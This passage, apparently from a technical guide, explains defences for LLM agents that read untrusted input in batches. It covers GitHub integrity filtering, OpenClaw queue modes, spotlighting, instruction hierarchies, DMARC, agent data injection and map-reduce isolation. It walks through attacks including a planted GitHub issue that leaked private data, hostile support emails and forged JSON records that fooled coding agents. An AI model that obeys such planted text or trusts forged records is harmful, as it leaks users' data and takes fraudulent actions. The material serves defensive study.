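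The pattern was also familiar from a May 2025 attack that Willison describes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner planted a malicious issue in a public repository. An agent using GitHub's official connector read the issue and disclosed private information about its user.

### GitHub's integrity filtering

GitHub's integrity filtering removes text by untrusted authors before the agent reads it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, compares this to a maintainer (someone who runs a project) deleting an off-topic comment from a discussion. Most agents would give that comment the same weight as any other. The filter sorts content into five levels, shown here from highest to lowest as GitHub defined them in May 2026.

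| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Merged | Code changes that the project has accepted into its main version |
| Approved | Text by the project's owners, members and collaborators; recognised bots; everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Text by contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Text by users with no earlier connection to the project |
| Blocked | Text by users the project has blocked |

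When the agent requests a list of issues, a gateway between the agent and GitHub intercepts the answer. It gives each issue a starting level based on the author's role and whether the repository is private. It then applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the blocked list, the issue becomes blocked, and nothing can raise it.
2. If the issue carries a refusal label, it drops to none.
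3. If the author is on a list of trusted users, it rises to approved.
4. If it carries an approval label, it rises to approved.
5. In all other cases, it keeps its starting level.

The gateway removes any item whose level is below the workflow's minimum and logs the removal. For public repositories, the default minimum is "approved". A stranger's bug report starts at "none", so the agent doesn't receive it. If a maintainer reads the report and adds a label that the developer has listed as an approval label, such as "safe-for-agent", the agent will receive the report on its next run. Developers can also let a maintainer's thumbs-up raise an item's level and a thumbs-down lower it. Since people can edit an issue after posting it, a developer who relies on approval labels should find out whether a later edit cancels the approval.

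The filter classifies text by the account that posted it. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything posted from it counts as approved, as GitHub Next acknowledges. Private repositories create a less obvious gap, because everything in them counts as approved and they have no default minimum. If the support company's software copies customer emails into a private repository as issues, strangers' words will get the same level as the staff's.

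According to GitHub Next, the filter also cannot prevent leaks between repositories, because the system labels private data but does not yet block its movement. Integrity filtering could therefore stop an attack like GitLost only by hiding the stranger's issue from the agent.

#### Why a triage bot cannot filter out strangers

Hiding strangers' issues doesn't work for a triage bot, an agent that sorts new issues, because many of those issues come from strangers. At the approved level, the bot would not see them unless a maintainer read and labeled each one first, and the maintainer would then have done most of the sorting by hand.

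GitHub's advice on which level a triage bot should use is inconsistent. GitHub's *Example*, as it stood in July 2026, recommends a triage agent called Repo Assist that supposedly sees all incoming content. But Repo Assist runs at the `unapproved` level, which excludes content from people with no earlier connection to the project, so it would miss a new user's first bug report. Another page of GitHub's documentation lists triage bots among the uses for the `none` level, the only setting at which the bot sees every report from users the project hasn't blocked.

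A bot that reads everything needs tight limits on what it can do. GitHub sets these through "safe outputs", a list of the changes a workflow may make. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs. The triage bot might only attach labels, while an agent that changes code reads nothing below the approved level. The developer must make sure that the triage bot can't attach an approval label. Otherwise a hostile issue could get the bot to label it as approved, and the more powerful agent would read it.

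The support agent is in the same position, because its customers are strangers too.

### Choosing what may share a batch

Even if the agent has to read strangers' messages, the developer can choose what else is in the context with them. The table compares four ways of grouping the support agent's items, assuming each of the 14 emails comes from a different customer.

| Group items by | What shares a context with the hostile email | Main weakness |
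|---|---|---|
| Sender | Only the attacker's other messages | An attacker may pass as another sender |
| Conversation | Everything in the same thread | Strangers can join a public thread |
| Trust level | 13 other emails and 3 public comments | Customers have no protection from one another |
| Permitted action | Whatever the same run needs to read | Software must know what an item is for before the model reads it |

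Grouping by sender suits most of the emails. It keeps a customer's correction next to the message it corrects, and it splits an attacker's messages from 40 addresses into 40 separate runs. Grouping by conversation works well for email between two people but poorly for a public issue, where a stranger's comment may sit between two from the staff.

Grouping by trust level is the easiest rule to apply and protects less than it seems to. It separates the hostile email from the owner's message and the alerts, so the false maintenance notice can't affect how the agent labels an alarm. But the email still shares a group with 16 other messages, down from 19. The alerts should have their own group, apart from the owner's message, because they may quote outside text.

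Permitted action matters for the owner's refund request because the agent needs a stranger's email to carry it out. Ordinary software can look up order 1182, find the customer's address and build a context from only the owner's message and that customer's emails. The hostile email enters the context only if its author is that customer or can pass as them. The customer could still try to influence the amount or destination of the refund, so this run needs further checks, but the other 13 customers' emails no longer affect it.

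A run that ranks emails or counts complaints has to read messages from many senders together. The developer can prevent that run from sending replies, issuing refunds or using memory, so an attacker can distort the result but can't make the agent act on it.

### OpenClaw's queue modes

Chat agents face the same choice whenever a message arrives during a run. OpenClaw makes this choice a setting with four modes. Its documentation changed during 2026, and the descriptions here follow the November version of its command queue page.

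| Mode | What happens to a message that arrives during a run | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Steer (the default) | It joins the current run before the model's next decision, if the run can accept it | Those of the person who started the run |
| Followup | It waits and gets its own turn | The sender's |
| Collect | It waits, and OpenClaw merges it with compatible messages into one turn | Those the merged messages have in common |
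| Interrupt | OpenClaw stops the current run and starts on the newest message | The sender's |

OpenClaw's collect mode can merge messages only if they share the same routing, authorization and execution settings. This prevents someone from gaining permissions by having their message merged with one from a person who has more, although the merged text can still influence how the agent handles the rest. In November 2026, Discord and Telegram messages each got their own turn even in collect mode, because OpenClaw has to be able to accept or reject each one individually. Messages with matching settings sent through OpenClaw's own chat interface could still merge.

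Steer mode is riskier in a shared chat. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* gives the example of Alice, who starts a run, and Bob, who writes in the same conversation during the run. As of November 2026, Bob's message joined the run by default, and the run kept Alice's permissions. Suppose only Alice is allowed to delete files on a server. If she asks the agent to clear out old logs and Bob adds that the backups can go too, the agent might delete the backups. OpenClaw records Bob as the author of his message but does not apply separate permissions to each message in a run. OpenClaw acknowledges in its documentation that Bob can influence actions that only Alice has permission to take.

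Collaborative steering may suit a few colleagues who trust each other and want to correct a task together. For a channel that customers can join, the developer should turn it off. Bob's message then waits for its own turn, which runs under Bob's identity and permissions. The message can still affect later turns, because the conversation keeps a shared history and "queueing does not isolate future turns from that history" (OpenClaw). Keeping Bob's words away from Alice's tasks would require a separate conversation.

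A flood of messages can also undo some of the separation. In November 2026, OpenClaw's queue held 20 messages per conversation by default. When it overflowed, OpenClaw dropped the oldest ones it could and put short summaries of them into an extra prompt. Each summary kept its sender's name, but messages that followup mode would have handled in separate turns could reach the model together. A developer can choose to reject new messages instead, but then an attacker could shut out honest senders by filling the queue.

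### Screening with classifiers

The developer can also run a classifier, a program that labels text as safe or hostile, over a group of items before the model reads them. GitHub Next considers this only a partial solution, because attackers rephrase their instructions, split them across several fields or surround them with harmless text. Maintainers who respond with stricter filters block more honest messages. PIGuard, the filter in the AutoDojo tests, had both problems.

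A developer can screen each message separately or the whole batch at once. Screening each message identifies which one to remove, but it creates many chances for a false alarm. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. The chance of at least one false alarm in a batch of 20 honest messages is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and the support agent would have about 29 false alarms a day. If the same classifier caught 90% of hostile messages, and three arrived each day, about two a week would still get through. More would get through if an attacker could try different wordings against the filter.

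Checking messages one at a time also can't detect an attack that depends on a combination of them. An attacker might send one email explaining that customers who quote code K7 have already had their refund approved, and another quoting K7 and asking for the money. The second email looks ordinary by itself, and the first could pass for a misunderstanding. A check would have to cover both emails to have a chance of connecting them.

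If a classifier reads the whole batch together, a flag doesn't show which item caused it, so the software has to process all 20 separately or find that item some other way. If the classifier is a language model, the hostile item may also influence its result. GitLost and the tests by Kim and colleagues both suggest that surrounding content can hide a request that a model would refuse if it appeared alone. Neither involved a dedicated classifier, but one that reads the whole batch could make the same mistake.

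The two checks therefore miss different attacks, and a developer who can run both should do so. What happens to a flagged message matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. Deleting it would discard emails from honest customers who write "you must refund me today". If the software instead handles the email in a separate run, where the agent can only draft a reply for a person to check, a false alarm causes a short delay for the customer. An email that passes should keep the trust level it got from its source, because a pass shows only that the classifier didn't recognise an attack.

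## Marking each message with its source

After the developer has grouped the items, the model still needs information about who sent each one. The support agent's software can distinguish the owner's one message from the 14 emails that strangers wrote. It can attach a provenance label to each item, which records where the item came from and how far the agent should trust it. Because the software attaches the label, the sender can't choose it.

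The software can print the label beside the email in the context, where the model can consider it. It can also keep the label in its own records and check it whenever the model requests an action. If a hostile email convinces the model that order 1190 needs a refund, a printed label alone won't stop the refund. A refund function that first checks whether the owner has named that order will refuse. GitHub's integrity filtering also enforces its labels, by having a gateway remove untrusted issues before the model can read them. Printed labels are easier to add because the developer only has to change the prompt.

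### Delimiters and spotlighting

The simplest printed label is a pair of markers, or delimiters, around outside text. *RAISED* describes the version that comes with AgentDojo. The software wraps each tool result separately in double angle quotation marks, and the system prompt explains these markers and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. An attacker who knows the markers can defeat this by typing a closing marker in an email, so that the rest of the email appears to be outside them.

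*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposes two stronger methods. In datamarking, software replaces the spaces in outside text with a symbol, so the mark runs through the whole text. In encoding, software converts the text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read. A simple letter-substitution cipher would be unsafe, because an attacker could write gibberish that the cipher would turn into a readable instruction.

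Hines and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 documents, each containing a planted instruction to reply only with a keyword. Delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from about 60%. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% when the model summarized documents and 8.0% when it answered questions about them. Encoding reduced it further, to 0% and 1.8%, but made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tasks. Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on the four benchmarks they tried. Hines and colleagues advise against plain delimiters.

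These models date from 2023, and the test was lenient because an attack counted as successful only if it took over the whole answer. If an agent answered 19 emails properly but added a phishing link to its reply to the twentieth, the attack would count as a failure.

The software can also pick a new random marker for every call, so that an attacker who has seen an old prompt can't reuse its marker. If the marker has *k* characters, each drawn from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is 1 in *N*ᵏ. Six characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits give odds of about 1 in 2.2 billion.

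The reason spotlighting works is less clear. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. Experiments showed that it worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, which made the model less likely to recognise them as an instruction. The markers may therefore protect the agent more by garbling the attack than by showing the text's source. The protection would then depend on how a model splits text into tokens, which varies between models and languages.

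Spotlighting also separates text into only two groups, marked and unmarked. If all 14 customer emails carry the same mark, the model can distinguish them from the developer's text, but the mark doesn't help it distinguish the attacker's email from the other 13.

### Structured fields and metadata envelopes

Software usually keeps senders apart by presenting each email as a record with named fields for the sender, subject and body, often in JSON. JSON uses quotation marks, colons and braces to show where fields and records begin and end. The email service fills in the sender's address, while the attacker writes the subject and body.

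OpenClaw separates the facts that its software determines about a message from text that other people can write. It puts the facts, such as which chat service delivered the message and whether the chat is private or a group, in a metadata envelope, a block in the system prompt that it describes to the model as authoritative. It puts chat history, quoted replies and forwarded messages in the user's part of the context, in blocks labelled as untrusted. Sender names go there too, because anyone can choose a display name that reads like an instruction. The system prompt also tells the model never to treat text in a message as metadata, even if it looks like metadata.

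OpenClaw's security documentation describes similar boundary markers for web pages, emails and attached files, with a line that labels the source as external. OpenClaw also deletes certain strings that self-hosted models use to mark the start of a system message or a user's turn, because some model servers would otherwise treat such a string as a real boundary even in the middle of an email. According to the documentation, deleting these strings closes one specific gap and doesn't replace limits on tools.

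Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, reports on nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company, where the envelope was meant to stop people from impersonating an owner by copying the owner's display name. Maiti says the envelope is cryptographically structured and identifies the sender. Neither is true of the format's second version, whose trusted block is unsigned plain text that omits the sender. Maiti calls the envelope the most brittle of the company's four layers because it relies on the model to follow instructions about how to read its input, but gives no attack success rate for it.

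A model that followed every label would still make mistakes if the software assigned the wrong ones. This happened repeatedly in OpenClaw during 2026. Sonatype's *CVE 2026 24764* describes versions that could copy the topic of a Slack channel into the system prompt. According to GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), messages that wake the agent could enter the context as trusted system text, and GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) describes the same problem with output from background programs. Corgea's *Agent hook events could enqueue trusted system events from unsanitized external input* describes another case, which the developers fixed by marking outside events as untrusted before they enter the queue. That is the right point to add the label, because later steps may no longer have a record of where the text came from.

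Enforced labels can also be wrong. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53860* (2026) describes how OpenClaw enforced a list of approved senders, but for one chat service checked it against details of the conversation, which participants could influence, rather than a stable sender identifier.

A correct label may also be too coarse. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied a draft standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. They had the browser give whoever registered a tool a credential that no script on the page could forge. The success rate of attacks that removed or replaced another script's tools then fell from 100% to 0%. But a malicious advertising script on the same page could still register its own tools and receive a valid credential for them, and the origin label showed only the website, which was the same for the honest scripts. The label "customer" in the support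 agent's batch has the same problem, because it applies to both the attacker and the attacker's intended victims.

### Training models to rank sources

A label helps only if the model gives it weight, so developers of models train them to do so. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instruction wins when two conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's current order, from most to least trusted, as system, developer, user and tool. They also define the rule exactly. Let *C*ᵢ be the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of source *i*, counting down from the most trusted, and let *B*₀ be all possible answers. Then

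*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each source can narrow the answers allowed by the sources above it, and the model ignores a source whose instructions would leave no answer. If the system prompt allows refunds only on the owner's authority, the model ignores an email that demands one. But the rule, read literally, would let an email make the agent end every reply with a link, because that request conflicts with nothing unless the developer has forbidden it. This is another reason for the system prompt to tell the model to treat items independently.

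Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks simple enough for a short program to grade. Each task had a trusted instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a gap for a less trusted message. An attacking model filled the gap, tested its text on GPT-5-Mini and revised it after each failure. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so nearly one attempt in eight still worked. Chat quality fell modestly, with the trained model's answers beating those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71% before training.

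StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses only two ranks. Software puts the developer's instruction in one part of the input and all outside text in another, with reserved markers between them, and deletes any copies of those markers from the outside text. The model then trains on examples with instructions planted in the outside text, where the correct answer ignores them. A successor called SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to favor the one that ignores the planted instruction. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists other approaches, including segment embeddings, which add a signal for the source to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. An attacker who can only write text can't type this signal, which is an advantage over printed markers, but the agent's developer can't add it to a rented model.

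*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out that a trained model may still give too much weight to the less trusted request. The ranks also depend on the software around the model. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that when agent software rebuilds a context, for example for a scheduled task, it can give outside text a higher rank than the text had when it arrived.

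Having too few ranks is the larger difficulty for batches. All 14 emails reach the model as tool results, so none outranks another. If the software fetches the owner's message with the same tool, that message has no more authority than the hostile email. The developer should put the owner's message in the user's part of the context instead.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tried to get around the shortage by printing a numbered rank beside each instruction. They wrote 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks, and even the best models completed fewer than half correctly. Changing only how the prompt expressed the ranks lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%. The tasks were harder than anything the support agent faces, since a typical coding task contained about ten conflicts and one mistake meant failure, but nobody was trying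 to deceive the models. A developer who invents a scale of trust for the prompt can't count on the model to apply it consistently.

### What email authentication proves

A label that gives a sender's address is useful only if the address is genuine. Anyone can type any address in an email's "From" line, so mail systems use three checks to detect forgeries.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving system checks the sending server against the list for the domain in the return address, which readers seldom see. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending system adds a digital signature, and the receiving system verifies it with a key that the signing domain has published. The domain that SPF or DKIM checks may differ from the one in the "From" line.

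DMARC connects these checks to the address that people see in the "From" line. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), was published in May 2026. A message passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" address. In strict mode, the two domains must be identical. In relaxed mode, they only need to belong to the same organisation, as mail.example.com and example.com do.

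A pass shows that the domain's owner authorized the use of its name for that message, but not which person wrote it, because all three checks authenticate domains. If the support company's owner sends instructions by email, a message that passes DMARC for the company's domain could have come from any employee, or from a newsletter service the company has authorized. Whether a message from a customer's webmail address came from that customer depends on how well the webmail provider prevents users from sending as one another and whether somebody has stolen the customer's password.

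DMARC also doesn't check the display name or the content, and it doesn't catch lookalike domains. An attacker who registers a domain one letter away from the company's can set up all three checks for it and pass them. If an agent had forwarded the October campaign's false invoice from the controller's mailbox, it would normally have passed too.

A DMARC failure doesn't prove that an email is forged, since some legitimate mail fails, for instance after a mailing list has altered it. Herr and Levine describe DMARC as one input to a filter's decision. A failure is a good reason for the support agent not to treat an email as evidence about an order, but it doesn't justify deleting the email. The software should take the result from its own mail server, because an attacker can write "DMARC: pass" in an email. A chat account that the owner must sign in to is better than email for anything that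 can authorize a refund, because it identifies a person and the software can record a stable account number instead of a name.

### Agent data injection

Choi and colleagues showed that an attacker may be able to make the model misread an item's label even when the software has labelled every item correctly. In their attack, called agent data injection, outside text imitates the format of trusted data. The body of a hostile email might contain text laid out like the end of one email record and the start of another, with the owner's address in the sender field. The model may then read the single email as two, the second apparently from the owner.

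An ordinary program would not make this mistake. When software writes the body into a JSON record, it adds a backslash before each quotation mark, so a parser, the program that reads the format, treats the record as one email with an odd body. A language model predicts text based on its training data instead of applying the format's rules, so text that merely resembles a boundary can have the same effect as a real one.

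Choi and colleagues use a formula to compare this with ordinary injection. In a simplified version of their notation, *M* is the model, *I* its instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text. In both attacks, the attacker can add *A* only to *U*.

Ordinary injection: *M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

Agent data injection: *M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

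In an ordinary injection, the model follows the attacker's text as an instruction, whereas in agent data injection it keeps working on the user's task but treats the text as a trusted fact. Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text doesn't address this, because the text doesn't have to contain any.

The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. When a user asked the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended in a discussion, a stranger's comment could appear to come from the maintainer, and the agent then ran the stranger's command. All three agents asked the user for approval first, but their explanations also attributed the comment to the maintainer. In another test, the text of a proposed code change imitated the record of an earlier tool call. The agents merged the code without reading it because they believed they had already inspected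 it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

#### The isolated test

Choi and colleagues first tested models outside an agent. They wrote 157 cases based on emails, calendar events, shared files, comments, bug reports, paper reviews and web pages. In each case, the model had to answer a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's data.

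The six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all date from the second half of 2025. On JSON data, between 31.3% and 43.3% of attacks succeeded. On web pages, where the software did not escape the attacker's characters, between 33.3% and 100% did. Attacks also worked when the imitation was inexact. On GPT-5.2, replacing the expected punctuation with other characters left the success rate on JSON between 35.8% and 43.3%. Forging a whole record mattered more than matching the punctuation. When the forged text was not a whole record, the success rate on JSON fell to between 11.8% and 20.0%.

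#### The AgentDojo test

They then ran a GPT-5.2 agent on 96 AgentDojo tasks, with 108 new attacks that forged data and 935 of the benchmark's existing injected instructions. Without an added defence, 0.2% of the injected instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the forgeries. Part of this gap exists because model developers have had years to train against injected instructions and little time to train against forged records. Newer models may resist the forgeries better. But the result shows that a low success rate for the standard attacks is weak evidence that an agent can't be misled about who sent what.

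| Defence | Forged data: attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but its agent completed little more than a third of the ordinary tasks. A weaker version of CaMeL with no tracking let through 25.0% of attacks. Another, with normal tracking, let through 23.1%, and a bug in it caused some data to lose its label. IsolateGPT, which plans its actions before it reads outside text, let through 40.7%.

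Defences that look for suspicious text or behaviour hardly helped. Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 forgeries, and 50.0% of them succeeded. When a second model checked whether the agent's actions fitted the user's request, 45.4% still succeeded. That model sent 14 cases to a person for review but gave the right reason in only one. The actions did fit the request. The user had asked for a payment, for example, and only the facts behind it were false.

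#### Why random suffixes fail on whole lists

Random suffixes require the fewest resources of these defences and are the most natural fit for a batch. The software adds six random characters that the attacker can't predict to each field name, so "sender" becomes "sender_" followed by the code. The prompt includes an instruction to trust only fields with the right code. On JSON data in the isolated test, the suffixes cut the attack success rate to between 0% and 3.0%. In AgentDojo, they stopped only 22 of the 53 attacks that had worked without them.

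Most of the difference comes from the kind of task. If the agent needs the sender of a particular email, it looks for the field with the right code, and a forged field doesn't match. The attacks that still succeeded added a fake entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole. To total a list of payments, for example, the agent adds up everything that looks like a payment without picking out any field by name, so it doesn't notice that the fake entry has the wrong code.

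Marking each message with its source works best when the agent looks up a single sender. It works worst when the agent has to rank, count or summarise messages, and batch work consists largely of such tasks. If the owner asks how many customers have complained about an outage, the agent could count one email that imitates three complaints as three. A daily summary might include a customer who doesn't exist.

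The software can do the counting instead of the model. It can give each item a random identifier, have the model return one verdict per identifier, reject any verdict for an identifier it never issued, and add up the rest. The email that imitates three complaints then counts once. This doesn't stop an attacker who sends three real emails from three addresses.

The identifiers have to be unpredictable. Forged buttons fooled three web-browsing agents because the agents numbered page elements in order, which let an attacker predict the real "Buy Now" button's number. ChatGPT Atlas, which used random identifiers, resisted the attack. In the isolated test with web pages, random identifiers cut the attack's success rate to 0% if the attacker guessed wrong, but a correct guess raised it to between 60% and 100%.

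#### What stripping characters costs

The other obvious remedy is to delete the characters that attackers use to imitate boundaries. Many different characters work, so the software has to delete a wide range, including quotation marks and brackets. Choi and colleagues found that this cut the attack success rate to 3.0% or less on JSON and to between 0% and 26.7% on web pages.

It also damaged harmless text. Without an attack, accuracy on JSON data fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%. Web addresses, file paths and the error messages that customers paste into support emails all need their punctuation. Stripping makes more sense for short fields with a known form, such as order numbers, where the software can remove everything except digits.

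Datamarking might expose a forgery with less effort. If the software marks only the body, the marks distinguish a forged sender line inside it from the real one. The version for Gemini also marks the sender field, so it would lose this advantage. Choi and colleagues did not test spotlighting, so this is a guess.

### Labelling the support agent's batch

The support agent's 20 items could carry both kinds of label. On each run, the software would give every item a new random identifier and keep a record of the item outside the model's context. To reply, attach a label or issue a refund, the model would have to supply an identifier, and the software would look up the rest in that record.

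| Items | Where the text goes | What the software records | What the software enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's message | User's part of the context | The signed-in account | Only orders named in this message can receive a refund |
| 14 customer emails | A separate tool result for each | Address, DMARC result and orders linked to the address | A reply goes only to the recorded address |
| 3 issue comments | A separate tool result for each | Account number on the code-hosting site | A reply goes only to that thread |
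| 2 monitoring alerts | A separate tool result for each, with copied text in its own field | Which monitoring system sent it | The agent can label the alert but not reply |

These records stay correct even if the model is deceived about who sent an email. The software takes the reply address from its own record, so a forged sender line can't redirect a reply. A message forged to look like the owner's can't authorize a refund for order 1190, because no message from the owner's account names that order.

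The refund for order 1182 is less secure, because the owner made it depend on whether the customer has asked for it. The software can require the model to name the email that contains the request, then check that the sender's address belongs to the order. This stops an attacker who forges the customer's request inside the attacker's own email. But the customer may have written only to ask when the parcel will arrive. If the hostile email leads the model to misread that question as a refund request, the model will name the customer's genuine email and the check will pass.

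The labels also don't control what a reply contains. The phishing link can still reach 13 customers, each at the correct address, and the attacker's own reply can still include another customer's details. The false maintenance notice can work with an accurate label, because the model may accept a claim about the alerts even when the label shows that it came from a stranger. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. The agent has to read outside text to make its decision, so the text can distort that decision even if it isn't phrased as a command.

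The label on an email also doesn't carry over to what the model writes after reading it. Any of the 20 items may have shaped the reply to one customer, and the software has no record of which ones did.

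## Giving each message its own context

Even careful labeling leaves the hostile email in the context where the model reads everyone else's mail. In BatchSafeBench, Yue and Yao found that one hostile question could change the answers to the others because they all shared a context. If the support agent's software makes a separate model call for each item, the model doesn't see the hostile email when it reads the other 19, so even a perfect attack can't change how it interprets them. But the model can no longer compare items, so a later step has to combine the results.

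This design follows from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. At a minimum, the agent can have no tools that could damage integrity or confidentiality. Its output must also do no harm later, for example through a link that leaks data or text that steers another agent. Willison, commenting on the paper, assumes that anyone who gets hostile text into a prompt controls everything the model then produces. Current models resist most attacks, so this overstates the risk, but it is a good assumption to design around because the developer then only has to ask what the worst possible output could do, not estimate how often attacks succeed.

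### The map-reduce pattern

The paper's map-reduce pattern is named after a method of spreading a large computation over many machines. In the map step, the software gives each item to a fresh model call with no tools and no earlier conversation. The model returns a value in a fixed format, such as yes or no. In the reduce step, ordinary code or a second model combines the values, and only this step can lead to an action.

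Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. If one model reads all the files, any file can contain instructions to collect other documents and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model call checks whether each file contains an invoice, and a second model writes and sends the email. An attacker can still get a malicious file treated as an invoice, but could have done the same by writing a realistic invoice. The second model must attach the files without reading them, or the attacker's text will reach a model that can send email.

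Separate calls also remove the interference that Xie and Alanwar measured between harmless items, although a model with random output may still answer the same message differently if called again.

### What each call may return

The safety of the second step depends on the values that reach it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows four types: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, and a choice from a list that the developer wrote in advance. A call can return several such values in one record, but no free text. An attacker can then influence which of the developer's words the second step receives, but can't add any.

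Numbers also need a limited range. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a check that accepts only numbers, but a number can be a thousand digits long, and its digits could encode a sentence. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent this kind of attack.

The researchers built three agents, each in an ordinary version and a version restricted to these types. In the restricted shopping agent, a model without tools reads each product review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for relevance. The restricted calendar agent turns an email thread into a list of proposed time slots. The restricted bug-fixing agent turns a bug report into a bug type, chosen from a list, and numbers that identify files and lines of code. The software numbers the files beforehand, so the model never has to return a file name.

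| Agent (model) | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, restricted | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, so the completion rates are more informative. Those rates didn't fall for the shopping and calendar agents, because scores and time slots gave the second step what it needed. The bug-fixing agent solved a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in bug reports, which often matter but can't be conveyed by line numbers. The tests counted only attacks that gave the agent a new task. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't stop a reviewer from lying about a product or a bug report from pointing to the wrong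 file.

Most providers let developers force a model's output into a given format. The software should still check every answer and replace any that fails with a fixed value such as "unreadable". An error message that quotes the faulty answer would deliver the attacker's text to the second step.

### Why free-text summaries bring the problem back

Having each call return a short summary instead can put the attacker's message back into a shared context, although a summary keeps details that any list of fields would miss. Suppose the hostile email says that the company has already approved refunds for everyone affected by the outage. An accurate summary repeats that claim, and the second model, which can issue refunds, reads it beside summaries of the 13 other customers' emails. The claim may even be more convincing than it was in the email, because the summary can leave out the clumsy wording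 that made the email look suspicious.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same weakness in an email assistant. A model without tools can still draft a reply containing instructions aimed at the people or agents who read it next. A length limit doesn't reliably fix this. For a coding agent that needs to know what outside software can do, they suggest passing on only a strictly formatted description, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that even this is safe, since an attacker can fit an instruction to delete files "for compliance" into a name of about that length.

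Free text is less dangerous when only a person reads it. For the daily summary, the software can use a separate call to summarize each item in one line, then show the lines as plain text, without links or images, beside the senders' addresses. The hostile email can falsify its own line and perhaps deceive the owner, but it can't change the lines about other customers.

### Combining the answers

Ordinary code is the safer way to combine the values, because it doesn't follow instructions hidden in messages. The attacker can still supply false values, so the developer should choose calculations that a few false values can't distort much. Suppose ten honest reviews each yield a score of 7 out of 10 and a hostile one yields 1,000. The average jumps to 97. If the software rejects scores above 10, the hostile review can raise the average only to 7.3. The median, or middle score, stays at 7 in either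 case, and it always falls within the range of the honest scores as long as they outnumber the false ones. Jacob and colleagues use the median in their shopping agent, and also tell the second step how many reviews there were.

Voting allows an exact guarantee. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents, some of which an attacker may have written. Their software reads each document in a separate call and counts the answers. If the leading answer is more than *k* votes ahead of the next, an attacker who adds *k* documents can't change the result, because each adds at most one vote and can't affect the votes from other documents. For example, if six customers report that the login page is down and two report that payments are, three hostile emails can't change the leading answer, though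 four could produce a tie.

When one of ten documents was hostile, this method guaranteed that Mistral-7B would correctly answer 71% of multiple-choice questions about the news, whatever the hostile document contained. This guarantee is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate, which covers only the attacks somebody tried.

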